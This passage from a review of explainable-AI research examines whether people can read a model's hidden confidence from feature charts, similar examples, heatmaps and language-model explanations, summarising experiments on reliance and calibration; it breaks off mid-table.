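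Another possibility is that the forest cover results understate how well participants can read confidence from explanations. Someone who knows nothing about trees has about a 50% chance of guessing correctly between two types, so following the model is the better choice even when its confidence is 58%. A participant could read the confidence perfectly from an explanation and still follow every prediction, just as someone who had read nothing from it would. Asking participants directly about the model's confidence would distinguish the two.

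But this cannot fully explain flat reliance. In the income task, participants gained nothing by overruling the model, even when its confidence was lowest, yet those who saw scores still followed its low-confidence predictions less than its high-confidence ones. People apparently respond to confidence when they notice it, even when they would do better to ignore it.

Two tasks are also too few to isolate the effect of familiarity, because predicting crime and predicting tree cover also differ in the facts involved, the difficulty of the cases, and how much participants care about the answer. A stronger test would compare people with different levels of knowledge on the same task. Wang and Yin's design allows this comparison, because they asked participants beforehand how familiar they were with the task. Better still, an experimenter could teach half the participants about trees and give everyone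 the same predictions and explanations.

### Digits and reviews

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) used tasks that need almost no special knowledge in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions*. With help from a neural network, 659 people identified handwritten digits and 665 judged whether reviews were positive or negative.

The researchers expected that explanations might indirectly reveal the model's uncertainty, and that users might change their decisions accordingly. Participants saw the image or review, the model's prediction, and the explanation, but no confidence score. This suggests that the model's uncertainty was hidden unless the explanation itself contained a number.

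Each participant saw either no explanation or one in an inductive, deductive or abductive style. Inductive explanations use examples to support a conclusion, and might show other images labelled "4" that resemble the one in question. Deductive explanations apply a general rule, such as that a 4 has an open top and a straight stem. Abductive explanations present the answer that best accounts for the evidence, and might highlight the strokes in this image that a 4 would explain better than a 9.

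Cau and colleagues separated cases that were hard for people from cases that the model was uncertain about, and also varied whether the model was right. Some digits were hard for people because strokes were missing, and others because they could be read as two different digits, such as a 4 that looked like a 9. For the reviews, the experimenters first tried standard readability formulas, but these depended too much on sentence length and selected reviews that people found easy. The experimenters instead used a model's estimate of noise in the data and checked it with users.

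They measured the model's uncertainty by the spread of predictions across repeated runs of the network, rather than by a confidence score. Del Prete and colleagues made the same kind of estimate of epistemic uncertainty for criminal defendants. An explanation of a single run cannot show this spread. Examples from the training data might hint at it, if the user can see that none of them looks much like the new case.

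In both tasks, inductive explanations led to overreliance. They were the most persuasive of the three styles, even when the model was wrong. This seems to conflict with the other study of explanations based on similar cases, in which doctors rejected more of a model's wrong predictions after seeing similar heartbeats. The results may differ because the heartbeat tool showed how many of the neighbours disagreed with the prediction. A few images that all support the predicted digit would give no such warning.

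Earlier work by Kenny and colleagues, which Cau and colleagues cite, fits this interpretation. It found that example-based explanations led people to see a model's mistakes as less incorrect. If a model labels an untidy 9 as a 4 and shows several untidy 4s, the user can see how it went wrong. The mistake then looks more reasonable, which may help the user understand the model but does not help them reject its answer.

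The effects of the abductive and deductive explanations depended on both the task and the level of model uncertainty, which is some evidence that uncertainty affected how those explanations worked. But an explanation that let people read the model's uncertainty should lower their agreement with uncertain predictions relative to certain ones for both digits and reviews. The pattern was complicated and differed between the two tasks, so it is not good evidence that people were reading uncertainty in a way that applied to both.

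The tasks may have given the explanations little chance to matter. Participants relied mainly on the digit image or the review itself, which let them form an opinion without the model's reasoning. They were also usually overconfident in their choices, especially about reviews. A loan officer is in a different position, because an applicant's file doesn't show whether the applicant will repay.

### Comparing the designs

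The experiments differ in so many ways that their results are less contradictory than they first appear.

| | Task | People per group | Type of model uncertainty | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Income | 9 | Confidence score in five bands | Switching stayed about level across confidence bands |
| Wang and Yin | Recidivism (more familiar) | About 156 | High or low confidence | Feature contributions had more of the three desirable properties |
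| Wang and Yin | Forest cover (less familiar) | About 112 | High or low confidence | Many explanations had none of the three |
| Cau and colleagues | Digits and reviews | About 165 | Spread across repeated runs | Inductive explanations caused overreliance, and effects of the others varied |

Group size is enough to reconcile the income and recidivism results, because a 10-point change in the reliance gap would probably be undetectable with nine people per group but clear with 156. The participants' knowledge may also have differed between the tasks, although the income task is hard to rank by knowledge because the numbers from 0 to 10 supplied much of what people did not already know.

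When studies measure only final accuracy, the results depend heavily on the gap between the model's accuracy and the user's. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception. People were right 51% of the time on their own, and the model was right 87% of the time. Explanations improved people's accuracy, but they also made people more willing to accept the model's predictions, right or wrong. By the earlier formula, each ten-point rise in indiscriminate switching would add 3.6 points to accuracy in that task, compared with 1 point in the income task. The same explanation could therefore look much more helpful in one experiment than in the other, even if users learned nothing from it about the model's confidence in either.

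Comparing reliance on right and wrong predictions avoids this problem, but as a measure of hidden confidence it has the limits already described. Alufaisan (2021) reports in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that users could to some extent tell when an AI was right, and that explanations did not significantly change this. The AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of users' accuracy.

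The form of the display may matter as much as the type of explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Dodge and colleagues of a model that discriminated unfairly. People were more alarmed when shown the few features that would flip a prediction if changed than when shown every feature's contribution. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by Cai and colleagues, in which people discovered more of a model's limitations when they saw examples from other classes than when they saw only examples from the intended class. Both displays draw attention to the answer the model did not give. The income chart also contained the evidence for that answer, but users had to weigh it against the other evidence themselves.

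## What people go by when they cannot see the confidence

A loan officer who cannot see the model's confidence still has to decide whether to follow its prediction. He might ask whether he would have given the same answer, or whether the model's reasons make sense. He might also feel reassured simply because the screen shows reasons. Any of these cues could lead him to reject some bad predictions, but they convey the hidden confidence only if they usually make him doubt a prediction made with 0.58 confidence more than one made with 0.96.

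### Agreement with one's own judgement

Lu and Yin studied how people judge a model when nobody tells them how often it is right. Participants read 22 facts about a speed date and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction, without an explanation or a confidence score, and could change their answer.

The first experiment had 301 participants. In a pilot study, at least 80% of people had given the same answer on each of the first 20 cases, and they had felt sure of it. These popular answers were right in 14 cases and wrong in 6. Lu and Yin set up three models that gave the popular answer in 100%, 70% or 40% of these cases, but each model was right in 14. The 40% model, for example, gave the popular answer in eight cases where that answer was right, and was also right in the six cases that most people got wrong.

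Participants then judged ten cases on which people tend to be unsure, and all three models made the same predictions. Those whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answer more often than those whose model had agreed least (p = .004), a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also believed their model was more accurate. They relied on it more both when it was right and when it was wrong, so past agreement had raised their opinion of the model as a whole without helping them choose which predictions to doubt.

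A user could also apply the same rule to single predictions, accepting those that match his own answer. Whether this works depends on whether he and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose a loan officer judges 70 of 100 applicants correctly and the model judges 80 correctly.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| They agree and are right | 56 | 70 |
| They agree and are wrong | 6 | 20 |
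| They disagree and the model is right | 24 | 10 |
| They disagree and the officer is right | 14 | 0 |

If the officer's and the model's mistakes are unrelated, the model is right in 90% of the cases where they agree and 63% of those where they disagree, so agreement is a sign that the model is right. But if both put too much weight on how long an applicant has held a job, and the officer is wrong whenever the model is, then the model is right in 78% of the cases where they agree and in all ten where they disagree. The officer would feel safest about the predictions most likely to be wrong and would resist the only ones that could correct him. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could compensate for them.

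Even when agreement is a good sign, it is a crude one. Suppose the officer would have approved two applicants himself, and the model approves one at 0.58 and the other at 0.96. He cannot tell from the agreement which approval the model is more confident in.

In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right 50% or 80% of the time. Participants then relied more on the more accurate model, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect overall. An accuracy figure can replace the agreement heuristic, but it is the same for every prediction, so users still cannot tell from it how confident the model is in any one of them.

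The third experiment varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing on cases they felt sure about lowered their later reliance on the model if they had also felt sure on the cases where they agreed, but made no significant difference if they had mostly agreed on cases they were unsure about. Lu and Yin suggest that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they are sure of. These results come from 308 of the 402 participants, because Lu and Yin excluded some people to make the amount of agreement comparable between the groups.

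### Intuitions about features

An explanation lets users compare the model's reasons, as well as its answers, with their own. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they did this. Half predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Most participants had experience with machine learning.

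Every participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model that was right about ten of them. For eight cases, they saw feature contributions from LIME. For the other eight, they saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer.

Some participants overrode the model because they already had a strong opinion about the answer. One ignored the prediction because they knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot. Others objected to how the model had used the features. For instance, they combined age, education and occupation into a "career stage" and complained that the model gave age too little weight. Another participant saw that the model had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not mainly a professor.

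Participants sometimes rejected correct predictions over small disagreements, such as "the weight for occupation is not high enough". Such objections often apply as much to a prediction with 0.96 confidence as to one with 0.58.

A few participants noticed something closer to the model's confidence, namely that the contributions pointed in both directions about equally. Chen and colleagues measured this by taking the difference between the total of the positive contributions and the total of the negative ones, and marking the quarter of cases where it was smallest. Apart from the missing base value, this is the sum that a user would need to work out the confidence. For the neighbours, they recorded how many of the two the model had got wrong. Their counts for the income task, which 13 people did, give these percentages:

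| What the explanation showed | Number of decisions | Model was right | Participant's final answer agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions nearly cancelled out | 33 | 39% | 88% |
| Contributions favoured one answer more clearly | 71 | 73% | 83% |
| Model wrong about both neighbours | 13 | 0% | 15% |
| Model wrong about one neighbour | 25 | 64% | 72% |
| Model right about both neighbours | 66 | 74% | 95% |

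The model was right much less often when the contributions nearly cancelled out, so these near-ties were useful information. Yet participants agreed with these predictions slightly more often than with the others. When they saw neighbours, they agreed far less often as the number of the model's mistakes on them rose. The comments fit these figures. Most people who saw that the model had misjudged both neighbours were eager to discredit its prediction, but participants commented on contributions that pointed both ways in only two of the cases where the model was wrong and they had at first been right.

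This study is the most direct evidence that users can miss a sign of low confidence even while looking at the bars and talking about them. But it is small and exploratory, with many wrong predictions included on purpose, and some of the differences may be due to the cases rather than the explanations.

The neighbours showed the model's record on similar cases, not its confidence. A model could misjudge both neighbours with 0.95 confidence, then make the same mistake on the new case with the same confidence. The user would then have good reason to doubt the prediction, even though its confidence score made it look safe. This works only if the designer includes cases the model got wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that Wang and Yin's nearest neighbours were less helpful partly because they included only examples the model had predicted correctly.

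Seeing neighbours raised participants' accuracy over their own first answers, from 61.1% to 71.1% on incomes and from 60.0% to 71.2% on biographies. The model alone scored 62.5%. With contributions, accuracy was 60.6% on incomes and 64.4% on biographies, partly because participants abandoned correct answers. In 18 cases, a participant whose first answer was right switched to a wrong one after seeing the model's wrong prediction and its contributions. In eight of these, the participant said they had only a weak opinion, and in six they found the explanation sensible. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation but relied on the model anyway.

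Users' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Ten participants preferred neighbours and eleven preferred contributions, but seven of those eleven had done better with neighbours.

### Grounds for doubt

The neighbours in this study gave people a specific reason to distrust a prediction. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter et al., 2022) tested explanations on a task where such reasons matter a great deal. Its 501 participants went on a virtual mushroom hunt with an app that classified each mushroom from a photograph. Some edible mushrooms closely resemble poisonous ones. The edible parasol, for example, looks much like the death cap, and eating about 30 grams of death cap is fatal.

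A control group used the app without explanations, and three other groups each saw one type of explanation. Grad-CAM coloured the parts of the photograph that most influenced the classification. The nearest-neighbours explanation showed similar photographs. The third type, based on network dissection, linked the coloured regions to mushroom-related concepts.

Nearest neighbours improved decisions most, but the effects varied from one mushroom to another. All three types of explanation seemed to work best when they showed a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, an overview by the same team, reports that the researchers had noticed while choosing photographs that some explanations were "reassuring" and others raised concerns, as when Grad-CAM highlighted only strange regions in the background. The researchers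 deliberately included both kinds.

People unsurprisingly decide better when worrying explanations accompany wrong answers, but the practical benefit depends on how often that happens compared with how often they accompany right ones. Suppose an app is right about 80 mushrooms out of 100, and gives worrying explanations for 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. That is eight right answers and eight wrong ones, so an answer with a worrying explanation has a 50% chance of being right, while one with a reassuring explanation has an 86% chance. If the app gives worrying explanations for 20% of both right and wrong answers, the chance is 80% either way, and the explanation doesn't help the user judge the answer. The experiment can't be used to estimate these rates in a forest, because the researchers picked the photographs. Only two of the mushrooms had both a wrong classification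 and a worrying nearest-neighbour explanation.

A model can also be confident when its explanation looks worrying. A classifier that has learned to recognise a mushroom species by the leaves around it might be 97% confident about a photograph of a different species among the same leaves. Grad-CAM would highlight the leaves, and the user would be right to object. The explanation is valuable here because it exposes a problem that the confidence score does not.

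The team's earlier work supports this reading. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) found that explanations combining Grad-CAM with nearest neighbours improved decisions among 410 people. The team repeated the result with 328 visitors to an arts festival. In both studies, everyone could see a percentage for each species the app suggested, whether or not they saw explanations. The explanations therefore helped people who could already see the app's confidence and did not have to infer it. The experiment with 501 people used new versions of the same app, so it may not have hidden the confidence either.

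Leichtmann and colleagues found no effect of people's knowledge of mushrooms on how well they did, but familiarity seemed to matter in Wang and Yin's experiments. Perhaps knowledge matters less in the mushroom study because anyone can see that two photographs look different.

Experts can check more. In *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), factory workers made 9,600 assessments of whether electronic products had defects, and they did better with a heatmap and the model's prediction than with the prediction alone. A worker can check the solder joint that a heatmap marks without knowing the model's confidence, just as a user can check the highlighted path in Fok's maze.

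### Reassurance from having an explanation

An explanation can also make people surer of their answer without giving them any grounds for it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Twenty-seven students solved up to 16 visual puzzles that required finding the missing panel in a pattern. They answered and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then did so again after seeing the model's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a few lines of text from a language model.

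| | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The model's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. After the explanation, their confidence rose significantly (p = .010), but their accuracy did not change significantly (p = .960). Explanations did not help people catch mistakes. When the model was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the model was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%.

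The experiment does not prove that an explanation reassures people merely by being there. By the third stage, participants had also spent longer on the puzzle and had just been asked to reconsider it, which could have raised their confidence by itself. A control group with a third stage but no explanation would test this, and a group with an irrelevant explanation would show whether the content mattered. Confidence also rose by only a fifth of a point on the scale. With 27 participants, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit to accuracy.

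Other work makes the reassurance effect plausible. Chen and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people often assume a system is trustworthy just because it can explain itself. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners examined chest X-rays with help from an AI system, and written explanations led to significant overreliance. Adding saliency maps, which mark the regions of the image that influenced the model, reduced it. Perhaps the maps gave the practitioners something to compare with the X-ray. The length and fluency of a text can also reassure people, which matters most for explanations from language models.

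Like explanation A in the earlier example, general reassurance would make users agree more often with both confident and doubtful predictions, without widening the reliance gap.

### Whether users look at explanations

Users can judge a model's confidence from its explanation only if they look at the explanation. In the 2025 study *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants switched to wrong suggestions almost as often as to right ones. Many spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail.

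The comments that Chen and colleagues recorded suggest that how closely people study an explanation depends on their own confidence, not the model's. Participants with a strong opinion that matched the model's answer decided quickly, sometimes without checking the explanation. Those with a weak opinion studied it more closely, but tended to defer to the model if they found nothing wrong or could not make sense of it. A loan officer who is sure that an applicant will repay may never look at the chart showing that the model's confidence was 0.58.

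The type of explanation also matters. In the mushroom study, most of the festival visitors who saw both Grad-CAM and nearest neighbours said they had looked mainly at the neighbours, and many seemed to find Grad-CAM hard to understand.

Inattention makes a real effect harder to detect. If an explanation widens the reliance gap by 10 points among people who read it, but only half the participants read it, the average change is 5 points. An experiment that needed 36 people per group to detect a 10-point change would then need about 144.

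Designers can make people more attentive, but attention is not enough. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures such as slowing users down led them to rely on the system more appropriately, although they liked it less. Participants in Chen and colleagues' own study thought aloud, so they could hardly ignore the explanations, yet they still accepted most of the predictions whose contributions nearly cancelled out.

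### Separating the model's confidence from the user's judgement

Any of these cues could affect the reliance gap. Experimenters can balance easy and hard cases, as Cau and colleagues did, but two applicants still differ in other ways that could affect a loan officer.

A stricter test keeps the applicant and the prediction the same and changes only the model. Suppose two calibrated models, trained on different information, both predict that the applicant will repay, one with 96% confidence and the other with 57%. The experimenter randomly assigns each officer to one of the models and shows only some officers its explanation. Officers who see no explanation have identical screens, so their reliance can differ between the two models only by chance. If reliance differs by more than chance among officers who see explanations, the explanations must be the cause.

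The officers could still be reacting to the reasons rather than the confidence. To separate these, the experimenter can add two more models that give the same confidence levels for a reason most people would find unconvincing. With a base value of 0, the contributions might be:

| | Sensible main reason | Unconvincing main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 96% confidence | income +3.5, missed payment −0.4 | postcode +3.5, missed payment −0.4 |
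| 57% confidence | income +3.5, missed payment −3.2 | postcode +3.5, missed payment −3.2 |

An officer who judges the reasons will trust the two predictions based on income more than the two based on postcode. An officer who looks only at the longest bar will treat all four predictions alike, because that bar is always +3.5. Only an officer who weighs the bars against each other will trust the two predictions in the top row more than the two in the bottom row.

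Asking officers to estimate the model's confidence would complete the test. An officer who has met the applicant may put her chance of repaying at 80% whichever explanation he sees. But if he has inferred the model's confidence from the explanation, his estimate of that confidence will still be much higher for models that are 96% confident than for models that are 57% confident.

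## Written explanations from language models

SHAP contributions add up to the model's output, so a user can calculate the model's confidence from a complete chart. A written explanation has no such numbers to add up. If a language model writes the loan officer a note about an applicant's steady income and single late payment, the same note could accompany a probability of 0.58 or 0.96.

The way a language model generates text makes a mismatch between its explanation and its uncertainty likely. It writes one small piece at a time, choosing each based on how probable it is given the preceding text. When the model explains an answer it has already given, that text contains the answer but usually not the probability the model assigned to it. The model then continues with what typically follows such an answer, which is an argument for it.

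That case may mention contrary evidence without showing how much it mattered. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether a 28-year-old manager earned more than $108,000 a year. She had large capital gains but worked only 28 hours a week, like the investor in the SHAP chart whose short hours nearly cancelled out her capital gains. GPT-4o answered yes. Its plain explanation mentioned the short week but discounted it because executives often receive bonuses and stock options. A version written to persuade presented the short week as a possible sign of a high hourly wage, and a propaganda version called it "a strategic choice". None of the three shows how close her hours came to changing the answer, so a reader can judge the model's confidence only by the explanation's tone, length and detail.

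### Estimating confidence from the text

Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can read a model's uncertainty from its written explanations. For comparison, they also measured the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D as its next piece of text, and rescaled them to add up to 1. If C was highest at 0.46, the model answered C with a confidence of 0.46. Short-answer questions have too many possible answers to list, so the researchers let the model answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

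GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and Google's PaLM2 each answered 350 exam-style questions, and gpt-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers spread the questions fairly evenly over the range of confidence. GPT-3.5 got 55% right, PaLM2 got 50%, and gpt-4o-mini got 63%.

The model then explained its answer in response to a second prompt. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but without any scores, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Such estimates can reflect the reader's own opinion as well as the model's confidence, but most participants knew little about the exam subjects.

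The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's confidence using two measures, calibration error and AUC. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into bands by confidence. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The difference between people's calibration error and the model's is called the calibration gap, and the difference in AUC is called the discrimination gap.

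| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of the model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error of people's estimates, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error of people's estimates, wording matched to confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC of the model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC of people's estimates, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
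| AUC of people's estimates, wording matched to confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who knew the model's exact confidence and repeated it would have had an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Even the participants' small advantage may not have come from the explanations, because they sometimes knew the answer themselves.

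On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by overestimating the model. The choice of questions may partly explain this, because GPT-3.5 was right on 63% of the full collection and people may have expected the same accuracy on the selected questions. But people also overestimated PaLM2, which was about as accurate on the selected questions as on the full collection.

### Hedges and length

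The second experiment varied the wording by prompting the model to write that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, either at length, briefly, or in a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the bare statements had about nine. Each question appeared in all nine versions across the 179 participants, regardless of the model's actual confidence.

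People responded strongly to the hedges, giving lower estimates for every model when the text expressed less certainty. The Bayes factors were above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times more likely if the wording made a difference than if it made none.

Participants also gave higher estimates for long explanations than for short ones (Bayes factor of 25), and higher estimates for short explanations than for bare statements (Bayes factor above 100). The long explanations contained reasons that a reader could have checked, but they did not help participants separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Both figures are low partly because the hedges in this experiment were unrelated to the model's confidence.

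Length is an especially poor cue because a designer can change it without changing the model's confidence. If a bank set its software to write three paragraphs instead of one, its officers would probably feel surer of every recommendation, including those the model was unsure about.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, using only the judgements in which it already did. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match at a confidence of 0.65 or below, "somewhat sure" between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" above 0.75. In these judgements, the gap between people's AUC and the AUC of the model's own confidence was between a third and two thirds smaller than with ordinary explanations.

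No participant saw a consistent set of matched explanations, and the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.694 with the chosen thresholds and averaged 0.649 over all the thresholds they tried. Both are better than the 0.589 for ordinary explanations. People who used a consistent system for longer might learn to rely on its hedges more.

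The prompts in this experiment also changed the reasons the model gave. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the right answer was that they then have the same velocity. When GPT-3.5 had to explain why it was not sure, it suggested that the carts might move in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. The short version of its explanation ended by choosing a different answer. Because the model produced these doubts on request, they don't show why its confidence might have been low.

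A third experiment, with 81 people, largely avoided this problem by having the model rewrite its ordinary explanation in a more or less certain tone while keeping mostly the same reasons. Matching the tone to the model's confidence raised AUC to 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2, so changing the tone seems to be enough to raise AUC.

Matched wording improved participants' estimates but not their answers, because people who correctly doubted the model's answer rarely knew a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own final answer, which agreed with the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases.

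Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). However, *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) points out that the hedges in models' text often fail to reflect the models' uncertainty. In the matched judgements, the hedge was informative only because the researchers had measured the model's confidence and chosen wording to fit. Even then, the wording conveyed confidence only coarsely, since GPT-3.5 would have been "sure" at both 0.76 and 0.96. This does not show that people can infer a model's confidence from text it writes by itself.

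Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested, why ordinary explanations sound so certain. Developers train language models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model that has committed to an answer may also write whatever makes that answer look most likely.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation that sounds certain could affect people's decisions as well as their estimates. Marusich and colleagues tested this with 320 people, half of whom predicted incomes and half whether secondary-school students would pass a class. Each task had four groups of 40. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and each of the others also saw one type of explanation, either neutral, persuasive, or extremely persuasive. For the extremely persuasive type, the researchers requested "a propaganda and logical fallacies style"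 in the prompt.

GPT-4o was correct about 67% to 69% of the time on the students and 72% to 76% on the incomes. Its explanations appeared word by word, which made them harder to skip. Participants judged 20 cases after six practice cases, and learned after each one whether they were right. They saw no confidence score, and the researchers did not measure the model's confidence.

Explanations significantly affected how often people followed the model (p = .03). Participants who saw neutral explanations followed it more often than those who saw only the prediction (p = .03). Persuasive explanations had a similar effect, but it fell just short of significance. Reliance was lower with extreme explanations, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy (p = .44).

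When people saw only GPT-4o's prediction, they followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. When they also saw an explanation, this difference shrank, because reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and Marusich and colleagues show the change in a graph without reporting a significance test.

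Explanations could produce this pattern just by making people more likely to agree with the model. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and people follow 85% of its right predictions and 65% of its wrong ones. If an explanation persuades a third of those who would have rejected a prediction to follow it, whether or not it is right, people follow 90% of the right predictions and about 77% of the wrong ones. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 13. Their accuracy stays at 70% because the gains on right predictions offset the losses on wrong ones.

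Like other comparisons of right and wrong predictions, this one gives only indirect evidence about hidden confidence. But the difference should have grown if the explanations had conveyed useful doubts.

More persuasive writing seems to have had some drawbacks. People took much longer to decide after reading the extreme explanations, although the three kinds of text were similar in length. Across both tasks, 24 of the 80 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than GPT-4o, as were 25 of the 80 who read neutral explanations. The figures were 18 for persuasive explanations and 19 for extreme ones, but the differences were not significant.

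### Quiz teams with scores and explanations

People who see both a confidence score and a written explanation can choose which to rely on. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and competed alongside 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. On one type of question, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The tournament produced 1,440 such decisions.

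The paper reports that confidence scores did not strongly predict whether teams switched, whereas explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with 12% more appropriate switching. The players had good reason to disregard the scores, because choosing by confidence when people and AI disagreed was little better than chance. This was partly because a 90% score from one system did not mean the same as a 90% score from another.

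One question was which element lies midway between boron (element 5) and fluorine (element 9) in the periodic table. The correct answer is nitrogen, element 7. The first AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the second answered nitrogen with 87%. The first teammate's explanation used the right method but contained an arithmetic mistake. A player who followed the working could correct the mistake without knowing how confident either teammate was.

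It is hard to say how much the explanations mattered. An experienced player watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave when they revised their answers. Teams cited agreement with or between the AI systems in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, explanations in 4.4%, and confidence scores in 2.2%. Players may not have mentioned everything that influenced them. The explanations were also not assigned at random, so the systems that cited clues may have been better, or the questions may have been easier.

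The players, though experienced, also seem to have judged explanations partly by superficial features that a system could easily produce for a wrong answer. The researchers measured 57 features of each text and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the answer was right and whether the team chose it. Two of the best predictors of a right answer were a language model's ratings of how well the text showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The presence of quotations (70%) and similarity to the wording of the question (66%) predicted that the team would choose the answer. Only grounding in evidence was among the six best predictors of both correctness and choice.

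Teams learned more from the systems' results. On another type of question, where AI teammates could answer by themselves, a team could mute one for the rest of the game. Teams based this decision mostly on the system's recent accuracy, and eight of the nine scored more points than they would have without muting. When their two AI teammates disagreed, teams picked the right answer more often as the tournament went on, rising from 27.1% of the time to 75.0%. A track record helps users choose between systems or notice a weak topic, but it cannot show when a usually reliable system is unsure about one answer.

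### Naming the sources of uncertainty

The colliding carts example shows that a model asked to state its doubts may make some up. Sun and colleagues developed a method called CLUE that tries to tie the explanation to what actually makes the model uncertain. It is unrelated to Antorán and colleagues' method of the same name. It works on fact-checking, where a language model reads a claim and two or three pieces of evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.

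The method first measures uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities of the three answers:

u = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. Next, the software uses the model's attention weights, which control how much each word affects the processing of the others, to find strongly connected pairs of phrases, such as one in the claim and one in the evidence. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The software then puts the three strongest pairs into a prompt, and the original model explains how they affect its certainty. A second version also adjusts the attention weights during writing to give those phrases more influence.

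To test whether the explanations reflected the model's uncertainty, Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives or adverbs into the input. Some of these words changed the entropy a lot and others hardly at all. Faithful explanations should mention the influential words more often, so the researchers measured the correlation between a word's effect on entropy and how often the explanations mentioned it. They used 600 cases from each of two datasets and three models with 9 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2).

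When a basic prompt asked the models to explain their uncertainty, the correlation was negative in all six combinations of model and dataset, from −0.03 to −0.13, so the explanations were slightly less likely to mention words that mattered than words that did not. CLUE raised the correlation to as much as 0.102, which is clearly better but still weak. Its explanations covered at most 44% of the phrase pairs that the method had selected. Human raters found CLUE's explanations more helpful, more informative and more consistent with the input than those from the basic prompt, but the ratings do not measure whether readers can tell a confident prediction from a doubtful one.

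Warren and colleagues tested how CLUE's explanations affect decisions. For each of eight claims, 208 participants saw Qwen2.5's verdict of true or false and chose whether to use it or do more research. One group read explanations of the model's uncertainty, another read explanations of its verdict, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict. Because everyone also saw the model's certainty as a percentage, the experiment tested whether text adds anything to a displayed score, not whether people can infer the model's confidence from text alone.

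| | Used verdicts with high certainty | Used verdicts with low certainty | Reliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64.5% | 43.8% | 20.7 points |
| Verdict explanation | 65.6% | 50.0% | 15.6 points |
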